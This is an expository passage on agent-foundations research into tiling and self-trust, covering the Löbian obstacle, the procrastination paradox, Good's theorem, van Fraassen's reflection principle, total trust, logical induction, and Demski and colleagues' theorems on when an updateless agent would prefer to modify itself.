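To allow an unlimited number of rewrites, Fallenstein and Soares use Fallenstein's endless sequence and have the agent give later rewards less weight. Suppose each day's utility is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by 1/2 today, 1/4 tomorrow, 1/8 the day after, and so on. If a plan is worth 0.1 less than the default, the first five days are enough to show this, because all later days together are worth at most 1/32, or about 0.03. A finite calculation can therefore always refute a false claim that a plan is at least as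 good as the default, provided the utilities and weights are computable. This is the kind of claim that Fallenstein's sequence can handle.

*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gives a version of the result for causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The agent is a node that receives observations and influences other nodes. It builds a successor by making one of those nodes behave as an agent. It must first prove the same things as the agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model, but this version makes no allowance for interference, so the action must be certain to install the successor.

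Requiring certainty is too strict, because a cosmic ray or another agent could spoil the installation. Soares therefore gives a weaker condition that accounts for possible failure when comparing the new default with the old one. Suppose the old default is worth 0.4, the new one would be worth 0.5, and a failed installation is worth 0.1. If *q* is the chance of success, the agent needs 0.5*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.4, so *q* must be at least 75 percent.

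Soares's example is Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build and program other robots. A robot that knows the rules well enough can prove what program its action will install. Agents outside a simulation rarely know the rules this well. The agent also still has to prove the reliability premise, and the causal graph doesn't help with that.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose a different agent is in charge each day, all with the same code, and one of them must press a button, but it doesn't matter when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Suppose also that their theory includes the axiom that Löb's theorem shows to be unsafe, so that each agent can trust whatever its successor proves.

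- **Day 1:** The agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait. If tomorrow's agent waits, it will have a proof that a later agent will press, and whatever it proves is true. Someone will press the button either way, so today's agent waits.
- **Day 2:** The new agent is in the same position. It reasons in the same way about day 3, and waits.
- **Day 100:** Ninety-nine agents have waited, each with a proof. Nothing in the argument depends on the date, so this agent waits too.

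Nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox and compare it to a person who always plans to do a task later.

An inspector who looked at any one day would find nothing wrong. The agent followed its rule, its proof was valid, and there was still plenty of time. To see the mistake, let Pₙ be "some agent presses the button after day *n*". P₂ implies P₁, because anything that happens after day 2 also happens after day 1. Similarly, P₃ implies P₂, and so on. These implications hold even if nobody ever presses the button, since every Pₙ is then false. Each agent derives its conclusion from the next agent's, but no agent establishes it independently. The proof about the probe's fuel was different because it started from a known fact, the full tank.

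The agents' theory is therefore unsound, since it proves that someone will press the button, but nobody does. If they used ZFC without the extra axiom, the agent on day 1 couldn't complete the argument for waiting, so it would press the button. Fallenstein and Soares note that the Löbian obstacle saves ZFC from the paradox, and that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

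Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a related theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which a theory's axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" greater than every ordinary number. In such a model, the day on which someone presses the button can come after every ordinary day.

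Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also affects, in almost the same form, a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities in place of proofs. In the discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the commenter jessicata writes that reflective oracles have the same problem. The commenter says that researchers can build agents that do press the button, but that those agents lack the desired trust in their successors.

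### Deadlines and countdowns

A deadline removes the paradox. If some agent must press the button by day 30, the agent on day 30 can't leave it to anyone else, so it presses. Each earlier agent can work this out and safely approve waiting, because the press it relies on will actually happen.

More generally, the designers can attach a whole number to the task, require it to fall every time an agent waits, and forbid waiting at 0. The descending theories do this automatically. If the agent on day 1 uses T₅, the agents can put off pressing the button for five days, but the agent on day 6 uses T₀ and has no successor it can trust, so it presses. The measure must not be able to fall forever. Halving a number each day doesn't work, because 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never reaches 0. Weaver's κ's don't work either, because each of his agents may activate the next, and an endless line of agents that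 did only this would never reach G.

A deadline may leave the agent pressing the button on day 30 even if that is a bad day to do it. Discounting is more flexible. If pressing is worth 1 today and loses 10 percent of its value each day, waiting is worth at most 0.9, so an agent that must do at least as well as pressing now will press immediately. Jessicata thinks discounting would probably solve the problem, but is unsure whether people should want it. Discounting implies that a wonderful civilisation that ends after a very long time is almost as good as one that goes on indefinitely.

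### Proving that a safety proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) returns to the program that must say yes to chocolate and accept only successors that will keep doing so. Payor first defines a program as good if it says yes and so does every program reachable from it through a finite chain of accepted successors. The original program, which Payor calls a bot, accepts a successor if T proves that the successor is good.

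This bot can't approve a copy of itself, because T would have to prove that any program it proves good really is good, which is the reliability premise again.

Payor solves this by redefining "good". A program is good if it says yes to chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, T proves that the successor is good in this new sense. The bot uses this definition to vet successors. To approve a copy of itself, it needs to show only that if the copy accepts a program, T proves that program good. This is already the bot's rule for accepting successors, so the proof is trivial. The bot has to show that T's proofs will exist, but it doesn't have to show that what T proves is true.

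The bot's designers still have to assume that T is sound in order to conclude that every program in the chain says yes. The bot accepts a successor only if T proves it good. If T is sound, that successor is good, so it says yes and accepts only successors that T proves good. The same reasoning applies to each later program in the chain.

The new bot accepts the old bot and every successor that the old bot accepted. But it rejects a program that searches for a proof that a safety proof exists, rather than for the safety proof itself. To accept this program, it would have to assume that whenever T proves that a T-proof exists, the proof does exist. Payor calls the method "brittle" because it works only when the successor searches for the right kind of proof. He also notes that someone else proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

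It also wouldn't help with the button. Suppose an agent counts as good if it presses the button or hands over to an agent that T proves good. Consider an agent that hands over to its copy if T proves the copy good, and otherwise presses the button. This agent is good either way, and T can prove this, so every agent hands over and nobody presses the button. This can happen even if T is sound, because the agents are all good in the new sense, which no longer means that anyone will press the button. The chocolate problem avoids this because each program has to say yes itself.

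### How much the repairs achieve

A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* distinguished meliorizers, which improve on a fallback policy, from maximizers, which find the optimal strategy, and considered maximizers untenable. A third kind of agent, the satisficer, accepts any action that it can prove meets its criterion. The repairs work for some satisficers and meliorizers. With Fallenstein's sequence, a satisficer can approve successors indefinitely using sound theories, as long as a finite calculation would expose any violation of its criterion.

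That restriction is milder than it looks, because many safety criteria have this form and many other goals take it once they have a deadline. A greater weakness is that Fallenstein's axiom concerns whether a number codes a contradiction in ZFC, which has nothing to do with how well a successor reasons or why anyone would trust it. Łełyk and Walsh observe that sequences of this kind generally depend on self-reference or ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories alone. In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares considered finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem, and in 2025 Demski and colleagues wrote that the proof-based approach had faced "serious obstacles".

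A reader of Payor's post asked whether it would help to accept a small risk in each generation. If the chance of failure were at most 1 percent in the first generation, and that limit halved with each later one, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however long the chain became. Payor agreed that realistic agents may need probabilities, but asked why an agent should trust them.

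## Trusting a future choice when the action is uncertain

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can have a simple reason to trust its later choices. Suppose a prize worth 100 is in one of two boxes, A or B, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to hold it. The agent may open only one box. If it chooses now, either box has an expected value of 50. If it waits, its future self will first see a signal that indicates one of the boxes. The signal is right 80 percent of the time, whichever box holds the prize.

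The future self will open the box that the signal indicates. The signal indicates A if the prize is in A and the signal is right, or if the prize is in B and the signal is wrong. The probability that the future self opens A is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.5, so the present agent can predict the action no better than a coin toss. But if the future self opens A, the prize is there with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent, and the same holds for B. The present agent therefore values the future choice at 80.

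This is a criterion guarantee. The criterion is "worth 80 on average, given that my future self chose it", and both actions satisfy it. Without the condition that the future self chose it, each box is still worth only 50. The guarantee covers only the expected value, because the future self will open an empty box one time in five.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. If information is free, choosing after receiving it has at least as high an expected value as making the best choice now. Let U(*a*) be the value of option *a*, and let *a*\* be the option with the highest expected value now.

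1. After any signal *s*, the future self takes the best option given *s*. This is worth at least as much as *a*\* is worth given *s*.
2. Weight both values by the probability of *s* and add them up over all the signals. The average value of *a*\* after the signal is just its value now.
3. Therefore Σₛ P(*s*) · maxₐ E[U(*a*) | *s*] ≥ maxₐ E[U(*a*)].

In the two-box case, let *a*\* be box A. If the signal indicates A, the future self opens A too, so sticking with A and following the signal are both worth 80. If it indicates B, sticking with A is worth 20 and following the signal is worth 80. Sticking with A averages 50 and following the signal averages 80, so the signal is worth 30 to the agent.

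Information can also be worth nothing. Suppose the agent starts out 90 percent sure that the prize is in A. A signal for B raises the probability of B only to 0.08/0.26, or about 31 percent, so the future self will open A whichever signal it sees. The present agent can therefore predict the exact action, and waiting is worth 90, the same as choosing now. As in the argument for Vinge's principle, an agent that can predict the choice can make it now, so free information improves a choice only when the agent can't be sure beforehand what the choice will be.

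The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The information costs nothing, and the same options remain open. If the signal costs 40, waiting is worth 40, which is less than 50.
- The future self has the same goals. A future self that wanted to avoid the prize would open the other box, and waiting would be worth 20.
- The future self starts from the present agent's probabilities, updates them correctly on exactly what it has learned, and then takes the best option.
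- Waiting doesn't change the outcomes in some other way, for example by giving a rival time to move the prize.

The agent may also doubt the signal's stated reliability of 80 percent. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) models an agent that gives some weight to a signal's stated reliability and the rest to the possibility that the signal comes from another source. If the weights are 75 and 25 percent, and the other source is a coin toss, the signal is right with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725, so waiting is worth 72.5. Good's inequality still holds, because the agent can treat this mixture as its real signal.

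Doubt about a signal matters more when the signal is rare. In an example from Noor and Yang, a relative asks for money with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not, and an acquaintance does so with probability 0.0002 if in need and 0.0001 if not. Either request seems twice as likely if the person is in need. But suppose one text in a hundred is a scam that always asks for money. A request from the relative is still almost twice as likely if they are in need, but one from the acquaintance is only about 1.01 times as likely.

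### The reflection principle

Good's theorem requires the agent to know how its future self will learn. In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for deferring to a future belief that needs no such knowledge. His reflection principle is:

> P_now(A | P_later(A) = *r*) = *r*

If a person supposes that she will later give A a probability of *r*, she should now give A the same probability on that supposition. In the two-box case, the future self will end up giving box A a probability of either 80 or 20 percent. The present agent gives box A 80 percent on the supposition that the later figure will be 80, and 20 percent on the supposition that it will be 20. The average of the two is the agent's present probability of 50 percent.

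*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that anyone who satisfies Reflection will be happy to let her future self make any decision. The proof is Good's derivation with later opinions in place of signals. If the present self supposes that her future self will have a particular set of probabilities, she values every option exactly as the future self will, so she agrees that the future self's pick is the best. This is true for every set of probabilities she thinks possible, so she expects to do at least as well by waiting as by choosing now.

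### Forgetting, drugs and expected irrationality

Critics soon found cases in which people should not defer to their future beliefs. In William Talbott's 1991 example, someone who has just eaten spaghetti is certain that she did. In a year she will have forgotten, and will give it a probability of 10 percent because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten. Reflection requires her to give it 10 percent now, supposing that she will do so later. But she knows that the later figure will be so low only because she will have forgotten the meal.

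Also in 1991, David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that makes people confident they can fly. A person about to take it may expect to be 99 percent confident within the hour, but this gives her no reason to think she will be able to fly. People can also expect to reason badly without a drug. For example, a gambler may know that after five losses he will feel sure of winning the next round.

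These failures have different effects on the choice between the boxes:

| The future self | Its confidence in the box it opens | Chance that the box holds the prize | Value of waiting | Value of choosing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the signal correctly | 80% | 80% | 80 | 50 |
| Forgets where the prize is and gets no signal | 50% | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Takes a drug that makes it misread A as B and B as A | 80% | 20% | 20 | 50 |
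| Reads the signal correctly but is overconfident | 99% | 80% | 80 | 50 |

Forgetting is less harmful when a person loses only her reasons for a belief. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) describes someone who hears from a biologist that frogs have three livers. Years later she still believes it but has forgotten why. Schwarz points out that the belief may now be evidence for itself, because the person generally forms beliefs about animals on good grounds. An agent that deletes its reasoning but keeps its conclusions could therefore still deserve its earlier self's trust.

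Van Fraassen defended Reflection partly by comparing an opinion to a promise. A person who promises to come and adds that she probably won't has undermined her promise, and he thought people similarly undermine their opinions if they disown their future judgement. This seems a poor reply to the LSQ case, where the person has good evidence about what the drug does and may jump off a roof if she ignores it.

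His other argument was that a bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates the principle. Schwarz uses a bet of this kind against a person who builds a perfect duplicate of herself and her surroundings. On Monday, before the duplicate exists, she pays $0.90 for a ticket that pays $1 if she ever went to school. By Saturday she thinks she is just as likely to be the duplicate, who never went to school, so she sells the ticket back for $0.60. She could have foreseen this $0.30 loss. Schwarz concludes that she should have stayed confident that she was the original, because she learned nothing she hadn't expected to learn. He allows that there may be exceptions for people with reason to doubt their own rationality.

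An argument like this may show how someone ought to change her beliefs, but it doesn't show what she should think if she expects to change them badly. Christensen also noted that a bookmaker can exploit a husband and wife who disagree by trading with each of them, yet nobody concludes that spouses must share all their opinions.

A better defence is to restrict the principle. In 2009, R. A. Briggs showed that it holds for people who are certain they will update correctly on true evidence and certain of their own current probabilities. For everyone else, Briggs proposed correcting the later probability for the distortion they expect. A person who knows LSQ will add 99 points to her confidence can subtract them. This answers the counterexamples, but she must know how reliable her future self will be before she can defer to it.

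### Total trust

In the table, the overconfident future self violates Reflection but chooses between the boxes as well as anyone with its evidence could. It would do worse at other decisions. Suppose the signal names A and someone offers to sell the right to open A for 90. The overconfident future self values the box at 99, so it buys and loses 10 on average. An agent that knows which decisions its future self will face can therefore require less of that self than an agent that hands over control of everything.

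Dorst and colleagues ask what it takes to prefer another's choice in every decision problem. They speak of giving an "expert" power of attorney, where the expert may be another person or one's own future self. A person meets their condition, which they call Value, if she always expects the expert's choice to be worth at least as much as any option she could pick herself. They prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on estimates, total trust:

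> E_now(X | E_later(X) ≥ *t*) ≥ *t*, for every quantity X and every number *t*

E_now(X) is her estimate of a quantity X, such as the profit from a bet, and E_later(X) is the expert's. When she supposes that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, her own must be at least *t* too. Value requires this because, if it failed for some X and *t*, she would do better to take a fixed payment just below *t* than to let the expert choose between that payment and X. The expert would choose X whenever it estimated X at *t* or more, but in those cases she expects X to be worth less than the payment.

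Reflection requires her to adopt the expert's exact opinion once she learns it, whereas total trust requires only that she end up on the same side of every threshold. The difference matters when the expert is what Dorst and colleagues call modest, or unsure whether its opinions are the ones that deserve deference. A future self can be modest by being unsure what its own probabilities are.

Suppose the future self gives A a probability of 90 percent whenever the prize is in A, and gives B a probability of 80 percent whenever the prize is in B. The present self is undecided between the boxes but knows this rule. If it learned that the future self gave A exactly 90 percent, it could infer that the prize was in A and should give A 100 percent, not 90, so reflection fails. Yet the future self is always closer to the truth than the present self, which should gladly let it decide. If someone offers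 to sell the right to open A for 85, the future self buys when the prize is there and refuses when it isn't. The future self can't know its own probabilities for certain, because it could then make the same inference and find the prize.

Someone who satisfies Reflection can't leave open even a small chance that the expert is modest, meaning unsure of its own opinions. Total trust and an alternative called New Reflection both allow for that chance. Under New Reflection, a person defers to the opinion the expert would have after learning exactly what its opinions were. But this standard is too weak. An expert that gave 80 percent to the wrong box every time would meet it, because anyone who knew the expert's exact opinion could work out where the prize was, even though it would be foolish to let that expert choose the box.

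Trusting an expert about each statement separately is also not enough. Dorst and colleagues construct a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 in three cases, and a person gives these cases probabilities of 17, 56 and 27 percent. She expects to lose 0.26 by taking the bet. Under every set of probabilities she thinks the expert might have, the expected gain is at least 0.3, so the expert is sure to accept. Yet she trusts the expert about each statement, in the sense that whenever she supposes the expert gives a statement at least a certain probability, she gives it at least that probability too. Total trust rules out this expert because it also covers quantities, such as the bet's payoff.

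When the expert is certain of its own probabilities, Reflection and total trust coincide if they cover every question, but they can differ on a single question. For example, a statement might be true in cases 1 and 2 of four equally likely cases. The future self will know the truth in cases 1 and 4, but will give the statement 60 percent in cases 2 and 3. This violates Reflection, because the statement is true in only one of those two cases. But it is true in two of the three cases where the future self gives it at least 60 percent, and Dorst and colleagues show that the present self should let the future self make any decision that depends only on that statement. They remark that people trust their future selves about how busy they will be next month, but not about how hard to work today.

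A person can have total trust in an expert only if she already has probabilities for how the expert's opinions match the facts. The theorem describes what those probabilities must be like, but it doesn't provide evidence that the expert is any good.

### When the missing fact is a calculation

Now suppose the prize is in A if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, and in B if it is odd. The future self needs no signal, because it can calculate the digit. Good's theorem doesn't apply, since ordinary probability theory assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent would already know the digit and have nothing to gain by waiting.

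In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use this digit to explain how a reasoner can be uncertain about a fact even when it isn't missing any observations. They define a "logical inductor", which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises those probabilities each day while a slower process proves theorems. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Traders buy shares they consider too cheap and sell those they consider too expensive. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

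Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. It combines a growing number of trading strategies, each with a limited budget, into one large trader. On day *n*, it looks for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because each strategy's trades must vary continuously with the prices. The large trader's total gain is therefore less than $1, and since it can't make unlimited profits, neither can any strategy inside it.

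Logical inductors have a property much like the averaging in the two-box case. Over time, the probability an inductor gives a sentence today approaches its current estimate of the probability it will give tomorrow. If it expected to raise that probability tomorrow, a trader could buy shares in the sentence today and sell them at a profit.

### The self-trust theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later probabilities:

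> Eₙ[ **1**(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[ Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *n* is the present day, and *f*(*n*) is a later day, such as 2*n*.
- φₙ is the sentence in question on day *n*. An efficient program must be able to write out the whole sequence φ₁, φ₂ and so on, though the sentences may be very hard to settle.
- P_f(n)(φₙ) is the probability that the inductor will give φₙ on day *f*(*n*).
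- **1**(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false.
- pₙ is a threshold, such as 0.95.
- Ind is a gradual switch. It is 0 if the later probability is at or below the threshold, rises steadily just above it, and is 1 from a small distance δₙ upwards.
- Eₙ is the inductor's estimate on day *n*. It works this out from its probabilities that the quantity exceeds 0, 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on.
- ≳ means "at least", apart from an error that shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

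Dividing both sides by the estimate on the right gives, roughly, E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > *p*) ≳ *p*. For example, conditional on later assigning a sentence a probability above 95 percent, the inductor now assigns it a probability of at least about 95 percent. This may hold even if the inductor's current unconditional probability for the sentence is low.

The switch has to be gradual because some sentences refer to the inductor's own beliefs. Let φ be "on day *f*(*n*), the inductor will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false. An inductor that trusted its later self at an exact cut-off would have to give φ a probability of at least 0.5 conditional on this, even though it can prove that φ would then be false. The theorem doesn't require this when the switch is gradual. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017)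 describes the property as giving the inductor only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

This approximate trust avoids the Löbian obstacle. The inductor comes to expect its later probabilities to be good, with an error that shrinks over time, without asserting that whatever it later believes will be true. Similarly, if its axioms are consistent, it becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof shorter than any length it can compute for that day, but it never becomes certain that the axioms are consistent outright.

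The self-trust theorem has the same form as trusting an expert about each statement separately, which Dorst and colleagues found too weak to support every decision. A companion theorem, which covers quantities between 0 and 1, comes much closer to total trust. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with a bundle of goods. On the supposition that the inductor's later estimate of the bundle's value will be more than 70 cents, its present estimate is about equal to the expected later estimate, which is more than 70 cents.

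In the box example, suppose a new digit of π determines which box holds the prize each day, and the agent can wait long enough to calculate it. An inductor that has found no pattern in the digits gives each box a probability of about 50 percent. It trusts its later probability for A, which it expects to be close to 0 or 1. If the future self will open whichever box it then considers more likely to hold the prize, the inductor should eventually value waiting at nearly 100, even though it can't predict which box that will be.

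The rule "open the likelier box" is an addition to the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm is "not a decision-making algorithm". It doesn't choose which questions to think about or when to stop, so an agent that needed one digit might spend its time on other sentences. An agent also has to consider what would happen if it took an action that its own program will never take, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unclear how well logical inductors handle such questions.

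The theorem also gives no bound on the error on any particular day. Replacing an inductor's probabilities for the first million days with random numbers would still leave a logical inductor. A program also can't compute in general how long to wait. Suppose it could take any sentence and any confidence level below 1, and compute a day after which the inductor's probability stays above that level if the sentence is provable. An unprovable sentence's probability converges to a value below 1, so for some confidence level it would fall short after the computed day. A program could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking for such a shortfall, but no program can decide this for every sentence.

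An agent that must approve a successor today therefore can't use the theorem to tell whether its trust is already justified. The theorem also covers only the inductor's own later probabilities, not those of a successor that reasons by a different method. It doesn't establish whether an agent that used logical induction would choose to modify itself.

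## Agents that know only their own decision rule

A logical inductor comes to trust its later probabilities, but it has no rule for acting on them. Demski and colleagues start instead with an agent that knows its decision rule and knows that it will keep using it. The agent can also force itself to respond differently later, and they ask whether it would ever prefer to do so.

They say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. An agent might trust its future self if it could only force a single response, but not if it could also install better software. The definition also applies to two separate agents, as when a person decides whether to leave a machine's decisions alone.

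### Why they use expected utility instead of proof

Demski and colleagues build on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, a reasoner that could prove "if I give *p* a probability of at least 90 percent, then *p*" would also be able to prove *p*.

Let *p* be "0 = 1". Suppose the reasoner is certain that 0 = 1 is false, and knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 90 percent. This makes the condition in the "if" sentence false, so the reasoner can prove the whole sentence. But it can't prove that 0 = 1, so the probabilistic version of the theorem fails. A proof-based agent can't use this argument, because it would have to prove its own theory consistent.

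Löb's own argument also fails when probabilities replace proofs. It relies on the fact that when a theory proves a sentence, it can also prove that it does so. A reasoner that assigns a sentence a probability of 90 percent may be almost certain only that the probability it assigns is at least 89.9 percent. This gap can be arbitrarily small, but the argument works only if it is zero.

Removing an obstacle does not show that an agent will trust itself. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post about the system of probabilities that Armstrong had in mind, warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version of the theory and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* later set out conditions under which an expected-utility maximiser would tile, some of which a logical inductor meets in the limit.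 It warned that the proof might have serious problems.

Demski says he lost interest in the logical approach because he thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious than the logical ones. He also considers maximising expected value a better account of how agents behave. He would prove safety properties of the system as a whole, rather than have an agent prove that each of its actions is safe. He would also show that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when those assumptions are only roughly true.

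### Updateless decision theory

An agent that follows a standard decision theory sometimes has good reason to bind its future choices. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor of the agent's behavior flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45. Once the coin has landed on heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. Before the flip, that same agent would have modified itself to pay if it could.

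Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. It judges actions by its original probabilities, so it pays the $10 without needing to commit in advance.

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. For an observation *o*, it takes the action *a* with the highest value of

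E(*u* | my response to *o* is *a*),

where *u* is utility and E is the expected value under the agent's original probabilities. Dai found that this rule can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red in the other round, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4. It therefore presses red, though pressing green twice would pay more.

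Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies and picks the best. It sees that "green in both rounds" is worth $10 and chooses that.

### When one calculation settles every response

In Demski and colleagues' model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond to certain observations in certain ways. Each such action has a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the double is to wave the iron without touching the circuits. Any policy that includes self-modifications has an "effective" version, which replaces them with their doubles and writes the forced responses directly into the policy. The two versions behave the same outwardly.

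The theorems also assume that the environment is fair, meaning that the agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it decides. A fair environment may punish an agent for walking east, since the agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++. Without some assumption like this, no tiling theorem could hold, because the environment could reward agents for modifying themselves. For UDT 1.1, the assumption is that two policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility.

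A UDT 1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. Any such policy is worth exactly as much as its effective version, which has no self-modification. The agent may still be indifferent between the two, so the theorem doesn't rule out self-modification.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because it doesn't involve much trust. A UDT 1.1 agent knows its future responses because it has already chosen them all in one calculation. They also consider this unrealistic for powerful agents, which will have to do new thinking in new situations.

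A UDT 1.0 agent chooses each response separately and may be unsure about the others. Demski and colleagues first assume that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when considered separately. They prove that, under this assumption, the agent won't strictly prefer to modify itself. The assumption excludes traps like the red button, but they call it "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. They wanted the agent to reach that belief by reasoning about its decision rule.

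### Naming an action and describing it

The agent has to distinguish between two statements about its future, "I will turn left" and "I will do whatever maximises expected utility". Even if turning left maximises expected utility, the agent may not have worked that out, so it may value the two statements differently.

Demski and colleagues mark the difference with corner quotes. The contents of the quotes are worked out beforehand, and the agent considers only the result. They compare this to a feature of the programming language Python in which "Hello, {username}" turns into "Hello, Alice" before anyone sees it. Let argmax stand for "the action with the highest expected utility", π\* for the agent's own policy, and suppose that the action in question is turning left. Then:

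- E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = ⌜argmax⌝) is the value the agent gives to "I will turn left".
- E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = argmax) is the value it gives to "I will do whatever maximises expected utility".

The quotes show that the agent is considering a specific action, as in exact prediction, rather than only a criterion that its action will satisfy. The notation also lets the agent consider actions it won't take. If it will turn left, "I will turn right" is false, but as long as the agent doesn't know that, it can still work out what turning right would be worth.

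### The five assumptions

Suppose a delivery robot will reach a fork in the road tomorrow. Today it can lock its steering so that it will turn left, or so that it will turn right. It also has two harmless options. It can open the steering panel and close it again, which is the double of locking, or it can charge its battery, which helps on the longer road to the right. With invented numbers, its expected utilities are:

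| Today | Turns left tomorrow | Turns right tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Opens and closes the panel | 60 | 45 |
| Charges its battery | 60 | 50 |

Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.0 agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action if five assumptions hold:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** Each self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and the response it fixes is not itself a self-modification. The robot can lock tomorrow's turn, but it can't replace its decision rule.
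- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** A self-modification is worth the same as its harmless double followed by the same response. Locking the steering to the left is worth as much as opening and closing the panel today and turning left tomorrow anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** The agent looks for the best pair of responses, one for each observation. It values "I will take whichever later action belongs to the best pair" at least as highly as the best pair itself, provided that it responds to the first observation in the best way.
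- **Action Coordination:** The agent is certain that the best later action, considered separately, is also the one that belongs to the best pair. The red and green buttons violate this assumption.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** The agent is certain that whatever it does will be the action that maximises expected utility.

The last assumption is a criterion guarantee. It has no corner quotes around "the action that maximises expected utility", so the robot doesn't have to know whether it will turn left or right.

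### From the assumptions to the theorem

The proof starts from the value of a self-modification and moves, without ever reaching a lower value, to the value of a harmless action. For locking the steering to the right, the steps are:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, locking is worth the same as opening and closing the panel and then turning right, or 45.
2. The best harmless action to combine with turning right is charging the battery, which raises the value to 50.
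3. The best pair of actions includes turning left and is worth 60.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, after the better of the harmless actions, "I will take whichever turn belongs to the best pair" is also worth at least 60.
5. By Action Coordination, the robot can replace this with "I will take whichever turn has the highest expected utility", and the value stays the same.
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the robot is already certain that it will do this, so the statement adds nothing. The better harmless action is therefore worth at least 60 on its own.

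Locking the steering to the right is therefore worth less than leaving it alone. The same steps show that locking it to the left, which is worth 60, is no better than leaving it alone. Demski and colleagues' argument works with any other values in place of 45, 50 and 60, because each step depends only on the assumptions or on the fact that the maximum of a set of values is at least as large as each of them.

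An appendix contains an earlier version of the proof. In that version, the agent compares a self-modification only with that modification's double, so the robot would learn that locking the steering is no better than opening and closing the panel. However, this version needs the stronger coordination assumption that learning what the agent does at one observation never changes which action is best at another.

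### Knowing the value without knowing the action

Most of the difficulty is in step 4. Locking the steering to the left is worth 60. To decide whether to lock it, the robot has to estimate the value of its own free choice tomorrow without knowing which way it will turn. It will prefer to lock the steering if its estimate is 50, and to leave itself free if its estimate is 65. Faith in Joint Argmax requires an estimate of at least 60.

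The assumption is about the robot's estimate, which could be wrong, so it is more than the tautology that the action with the highest value has the highest value. Demski and colleagues point out that the agent need not know which action it will take, but must either know exactly how good that action is or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They consider this almost a violation of Vinge's principle, because the agent's estimate has to be as accurate as if it knew the action.

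The usual rules of probability make the assumption even more demanding. Suppose the robot charges its battery and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it will turn left tomorrow. The value of leaving itself free is then 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59, which is less than 60, so the robot prefers to lock its steering. Any doubt about turning left would lead to the same choice. If the robot thinks either turn is equally likely, the value is 55. An estimate of 50 would mean that it was certain it would turn right.

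An agent that averages in this way can be unsure of its action and still meet the assumption only if every action it thinks it might take is equally good, supposing it takes that action. The two boxes met this condition, because each was worth 80 if the future self chose it.

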